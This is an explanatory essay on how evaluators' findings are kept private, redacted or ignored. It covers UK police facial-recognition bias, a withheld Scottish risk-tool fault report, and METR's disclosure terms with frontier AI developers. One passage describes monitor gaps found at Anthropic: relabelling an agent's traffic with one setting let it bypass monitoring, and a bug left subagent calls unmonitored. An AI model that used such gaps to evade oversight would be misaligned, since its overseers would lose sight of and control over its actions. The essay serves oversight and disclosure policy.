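An evaluator can find a serious fault without anything changing, because the people who receive the findings may keep them private or decide to tolerate the fault. In the UK, the Home Office and police chiefs did both after the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's software, which searches custody photographs for the faces of unknown suspects.

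### A safer threshold that lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reconstructed the events from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body through which chief constables coordinate policing. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found the software more likely to suggest a wrong match if the search picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced this bias.

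It reversed that decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. One document described a once effective tactic that now "returned results of limited benefit".

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, about 15 months after the police chiefs learned of the bias. The Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than among men, and differences between ethnic groups.

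When it published the report, the Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". This happens mainly at low thresholds, and police were probably using one. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold.

The Home Office also replied that it took the findings seriously and had already bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". It added that trained officers reviewed every result before anyone took further action, but the Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar argument about human review in Bridges. The new algorithm, from Idemia, is a better answer to the findings. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it early in 2026 and expected it to become operational that year. However good its results, it cannot reduce the risk of a false match until forces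 switch to it, and in the meantime that risk depends on a Cognitec threshold that outsiders cannot check.

### Counting leads without counting correct ones

The higher threshold removed all possible matches from 42 in every 100 searches. Forces treated these as lost leads, but a possible match helps an investigation only if it shows the right person.

In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of people the software correctly found from 99.0% to 91.9%. The police's two settings are not public, so this is only a rough guide. If the loss in real searches was similar, most of the 42 results were false matches, and losing them saved officers work. But real CCTV pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's, and correct matches may score lower. The higher threshold could then have hidden many genuine suspects.

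Police could have measured the quality of the leads by sampling old searches and checking how many of the discarded candidates turned out to be the person in the picture. Nothing in Wilding and Boffey's account suggests that they did. The NPCC therefore weighed a measured bias against the loss of leads whose quality was unknown, and chose to keep the leads.

The evidence of harm was equally thin. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, so even a small error rate could have affected thousands of people.

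### Why nobody outside the police stopped the reversal

No rule set a date for publication. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar limit would have made the bias public by the end of 2024. The laboratory may still have been working on its full report then, but the police knew enough to change the threshold, so they could have published a short notice. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, responded to the report by calling for timely publication and for regulators to be told promptly about any known risk of bias.

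The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and called this "disappointing". She did not say anyone had broken a duty to report it, and there may have been no such duty. Organisations have to report breaches of personal data, such as leaks, but a finding that software is biased is not in itself such a breach. If the regulator had known in September 2024, it could have asked questions before the police lowered the threshold again.

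Even a well-informed outsider might have lacked the power to keep the safer setting. The NPCC had raised the threshold by its own decision and could lower it the same way. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who hold chief constables to account, each oversee one force and have no control over a national setting. Their association, the APCC (2025), said that the failures "have been known for some time" but that the police had not shared them with leading bodies in the field or with the communities affected. The commissioners thought it was "more by luck than design" that no evidence of harm to an individual had emerged, and said that policing could not be left to "mark its own homework".

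A court might have intervened. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that it was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. But nobody could challenge a decision they did not know about. Bridges is also of limited help here, because it mainly requires a public body to look for bias. The police had looked and found some, and the ruling does not settle how much bias a force may knowingly accept.

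Prompt publication would not have solved all of this, since police could have announced the bias and lowered the threshold anyway. To prevent that, someone outside the police would need a say over the threshold. For example, the Home Office could make the threshold a condition of using the national database, and require an independent commissioner's consent to lower it. A weaker rule would let the police decide but make them publish the change, their reasons and an estimate of the extra false matches.

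### Scotland's unpublished fault report

The Scottish Government has published less about the faults in LS/CMI than the Home Office published about Cognitec. The outside firm's review of the IT system, known as the Leidos report, describes how the system works, lists its defects and rates the risk from each. Someone acting for a client asked for a copy under Scottish freedom of information law. Officials refused in December 2022 and again, after an internal review, on 31 March 2023.

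They had first relied on two exemptions. On review they dropped the one for trade secrets and kept section 30(c), which covers information whose release would be likely to cause substantial prejudice to the effective conduct of public affairs. The Scottish Government gave several reasons:

- The report shows how the information entered affects the score, so people could learn to manipulate their assessments.
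- Officials were still investigating the effect of the defects. Outside speculation could hinder them and delay the system's return.
- People who had been through an assessment might suffer distress, or ask about their own cases before officials had answers.

The requester argued that the client needed the report to assess the government's claims against it and defend itself. Officials gave this argument little weight because no case was before the courts.

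The worry about manipulation is reasonable for the parts of the report that explain scoring, but much weaker for the list of defects. A person facing assessment gains nothing from reading that the risk level sometimes failed to update when staff changed an answer, and the justice secretary had already told parliament about that defect. Officials could have removed the scoring rules and released the rest.

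The argument about distress is the least convincing. People whose risk level may have been wrong have the strongest reason to know what happened, and a lack of information can cause speculation. The ongoing investigation was a better reason for delay, but only a temporary one, and officials wrote that they were relying on the exemption "at this stage". A requester could therefore ask again when the investigation ends. They could also appeal to the Scottish Information Commissioner, who can read a withheld document before deciding whether the public should see it.

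A public body can avoid most of this argument by planning for publication when it hires the reviewer. The contract could require a full report for the people who will repair the system and a public version that leaves out the scoring rules.

### Disclosure options for frontier AI

Freedom of information law does not apply to private AI developers, so the public sees only what the developer and the evaluator agree to publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for embedded assessments: publishing nothing, only the fact that the assessment happened, a summary, or a detailed report with methods and evidence.

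Announcing an assessment without publishing its findings could be worse than saying nothing, because readers may assume that a developer who gave evaluators access must have good practices. A summary is more informative, but the developer and the evaluators may disagree about what to include. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even if it exposed an important weakness. Charnock and colleagues favour detailed reports at least once a quarter.

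More detail also means more secrets to protect, so one proposal would give developers a narrow right to redact. It cites terms proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A developer could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could correct factual errors and request redactions by a deadline but could not rewrite the conclusions. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to those conclusions.

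"Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories. Almost anything about how a developer trains, monitors or deploys its models could interest a competitor, so even a developer acting in good faith could redact most of the evidence. It therefore matters who settles disputes over redactions. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, which helps if the evaluator can describe the disagreement without revealing the secret. An independent arbiter who had promised confidentiality could go further and decide whether each redaction was justified.

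### The terms METR has had

METR's publications in 2026 show how much these terms vary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and did not require their approval of the report as a whole. However, Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR used. Charnock and colleagues add that the public version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

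For the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. In both cases, METR stated that its report noted any redactions that were important to its conclusions.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when it reviewed their text. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access. However, 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis under the newer arrangement.

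On 5 November, METR published two more pieces about Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The second is a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from either piece, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

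| METR publication | The developer's power over the text | What METR told readers about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, on four developers | Approve which non-public evidence METR used | No redaction was important to the conclusions unless noted |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, August | Redact anything non-public except the agreed scope and terms | The same |
| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions |
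| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Review of Anthropic on automated research, November | Redact anything non-public | The review describes every redaction that was important to the conclusions |

The written terms in October were the worst, but the review had no redactions, whereas the November report lacked most of its best evidence despite better terms. The subject probably explains much of this difference, because the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the November team saw extensive other data on how the company does research. Even an unused veto makes a published review less informative, as an exit clause would.

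Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible safety reason, since a method that speeds up AI research at one company would do the same at its rivals, but it is also a commercial reason. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more, because both would lead Anthropic to remove the same information.

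METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement. They are relying on it heavily, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers can fairly safely trust one careful evaluator to report clear evidence, but another expert might reach a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence, so a second evaluator with the same access would help.

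### When the private version points the other way

An evaluator who has read both the public and private versions of a developer's report can also say whether the public one gives a fair impression. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic wrote in each version of its August report about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

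METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought calling this about 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

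The October review, which covered the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, found a similar gap in the evidence about monitoring. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

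They had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring of AI agents was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that the monitoring did not cover all agent activity and could be disabled in simple ways. It left out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and the data used to train future models.

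There was good reason to withhold the details, since a model that had read how to switch off its monitor might do so, much as a person who had read LS/CMI's scoring rules might change their answers. But withholding them left the public with too favourable a picture of the monitoring. METR was able to correct this in a sentence, without revealing the examples. Nobody independent has done the same for the Leidos report, so the public cannot tell whether the unpublished defects are worse than the ones ministers described.

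It would therefore help if evaluators always said whether the withheld evidence should make readers more worried or less. If they say only that a redaction is material, readers know there is a gap but not how it should affect their view. Saying this will occasionally reveal something, as a developer might object, but someone who learns that the monitoring is weaker than it looks does not learn how to get round it.

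METR has also more than once agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while criticizing the case for it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR's confidence came partly from later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer can easily quote the agreement and ignore the criticism, because it doesn't have to change anything in response. A board or regulator could change that by asking for the missing evidence before the developer's next major release.

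### When to publish and whom to tell first

How long a finding should stay private depends on whether someone could exploit it. During its three-week pilot at Anthropic, METR found that part of the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass the monitor. Publishing this before it was fixed would have been reckless. But the delay can be short. METR also found a bug that left calls to subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task, unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

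Nobody could use the news about Cognitec in this way. The police had a partial remedy within weeks, so they had little reason to stay silent after that. A sensible rule might require the evaluator to tell the system's owner and the regulator at the same time, and to publish once the owner repairs the fault or a set period ends, whichever comes first. If an exploitable fault remains unrepaired at the deadline, the evaluator could publish that it exists and how serious it is, but not how to exploit it.

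The rule should cover reversals as well as findings. In September 2024 the police responded well to the finding of bias by raising the threshold, and a regulator who heard only about that might have closed the file. But the police lowered the threshold again in October, and that was the decision that most needed outside attention.

### Who can act on a bad finding

Charnock and colleagues find no sign of a formal escalation process in METR's account of its pilot at Anthropic. Anthropic fixed some serious faults quickly, but the account does not explain what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused. Several kinds of people can act on a bad finding, but each may have a reason not to.

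| Who | What they can do | What may stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | Fix the fault, change a setting or switch the system off | Their own operations bear the cost |
| Board or oversight committee | Overrule managers, delay a release | They may hear only the managers' account |
| Regulator | Investigate and order changes | It has to know about the problem, which has to fall within its powers |
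| Court | Rule a use unlawful, order disclosure or refuse to admit a result as evidence | Someone affected has to bring a case, which can take years |
| Buyer | Demand a repair, stop using the product | It may depend on the product or be too small to matter to the seller |

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators escalate their findings in stages. Evaluators would first report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepted, how it would carry them out and why it rejected others, then publish regular progress reports.

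The Cognitec case shows the risk of stopping at the first stage. The findings reached the most senior people in policing, who understood them and had the authority to act, but they chose the less safe setting because the safer one made their own work harder. A safety officer or board at an AI company could face the same pressure if a finding would delay a product or slow the company's research.

Charnock and colleagues would let the evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a government body in exceptional cases, such as an imminent danger or a possible breach of the law. They concede that developers may be less willing to admit evaluators on those terms while assessments are voluntary. The terms are still worth pressing for, because an evaluator who has found an urgent danger should not have to negotiate redactions before warning anyone who can stop it. They also want agreements to preserve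 evaluators' right to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three researchers gives both evaluators and staff reason to want such promises in writing.

A government body also needs the power to act on the report. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is less clear how far this power covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because the faults METR found at Anthropic concerned internal use.

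Gyges thinks an evaluator whose authority the developer can revoke is not a meaningful check. Escalation routes only partly answer this objection, because the developer also agreed to those routes. But they make a bad finding harder to suppress, since more people would know about it and the developer would have to explain why it did nothing.

Any of these people will find it easier to act if users have a fallback. Dutch probation officers could return to structured judgement while OxRec was paused, and Scottish social workers could use LS/CMI on paper. The police forces that complained about Cognitec's higher threshold had no better software ready, which may be one reason the NPCC gave way. An evaluator who expects bad results should therefore ask before the test what staff will use if they have to stop using the tool. For a frontier developer, the fallback might be an older model kept available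 for internal work, even if it is slower.

### Whether audits protect tools that should go

Some campaigners distrust audits because they want police to give up facial recognition or crime prediction altogether. They think an audit replaces the question of whether police should use a tool with the question of how well it works. The tool's owner can quote a good result against critics or respond to a bad one by promising a better version. Meanwhile, police keep using it, and the audit gives the impression that somebody has the matter under control.

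The Cognitec case gives them some support. The Home Office responded to reports of bias in one algorithm by pointing to an independent test of the next algorithm. It published the bad results alongside a consultation on police use of the technology, while the software remained in service. Essex Police relied on the laboratory's assessment of Corsight, although that test recorded too few errors to show that the software was fair. Accuracy tests also don't address the objection of people who don't want police to scan their faces at all. They might consider error-free software worse, because police would use it more.

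Gyges makes a similar charge about frontier AI, writing that the claim that METR could hold Anthropic in check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". The evidence so far does not support so harsh a charge, because METR has published criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed. But Gyges's argument would be stronger if a government treated embedded evaluators as a reason to delay regulation.

The main reply is that stopping a tool also requires evidence. The Dutch probation service suspended OxRec because inspectors had read its code. New York's medical examiner announced the end of FST after outsiders saw how it left out data. A laboratory hired by the Home Office produced the most damaging facts about Cognitec, including a false positive rate almost 100 times higher for Black women than for white women at certain settings. Without such evidence, officials have to choose between a supplier's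 assurances and a campaigner's objections, and they will usually keep using a tool they already have.

This reply answers objections about performance, but not the objection that the state should not do something, no matter how accurately it can do it. Parliaments and voters have to settle that objection, so an evaluator should avoid wording that seems to settle it. For example, an accuracy test can support the finding that "the software met our accuracy criteria at this threshold", but not the judgement that "the software is suitable for use".

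Evaluators can also make an audit harder to misuse by asking the owner to state publicly, before the test, which results would lead it to stop. If the NPCC had announced how large a gap in false matches between ethnic groups it would accept, it could still have lowered the threshold in October 2024, but only by openly breaking its own rule. If an owner says that no result would make it stop, the evaluator has good reason to turn down the work.
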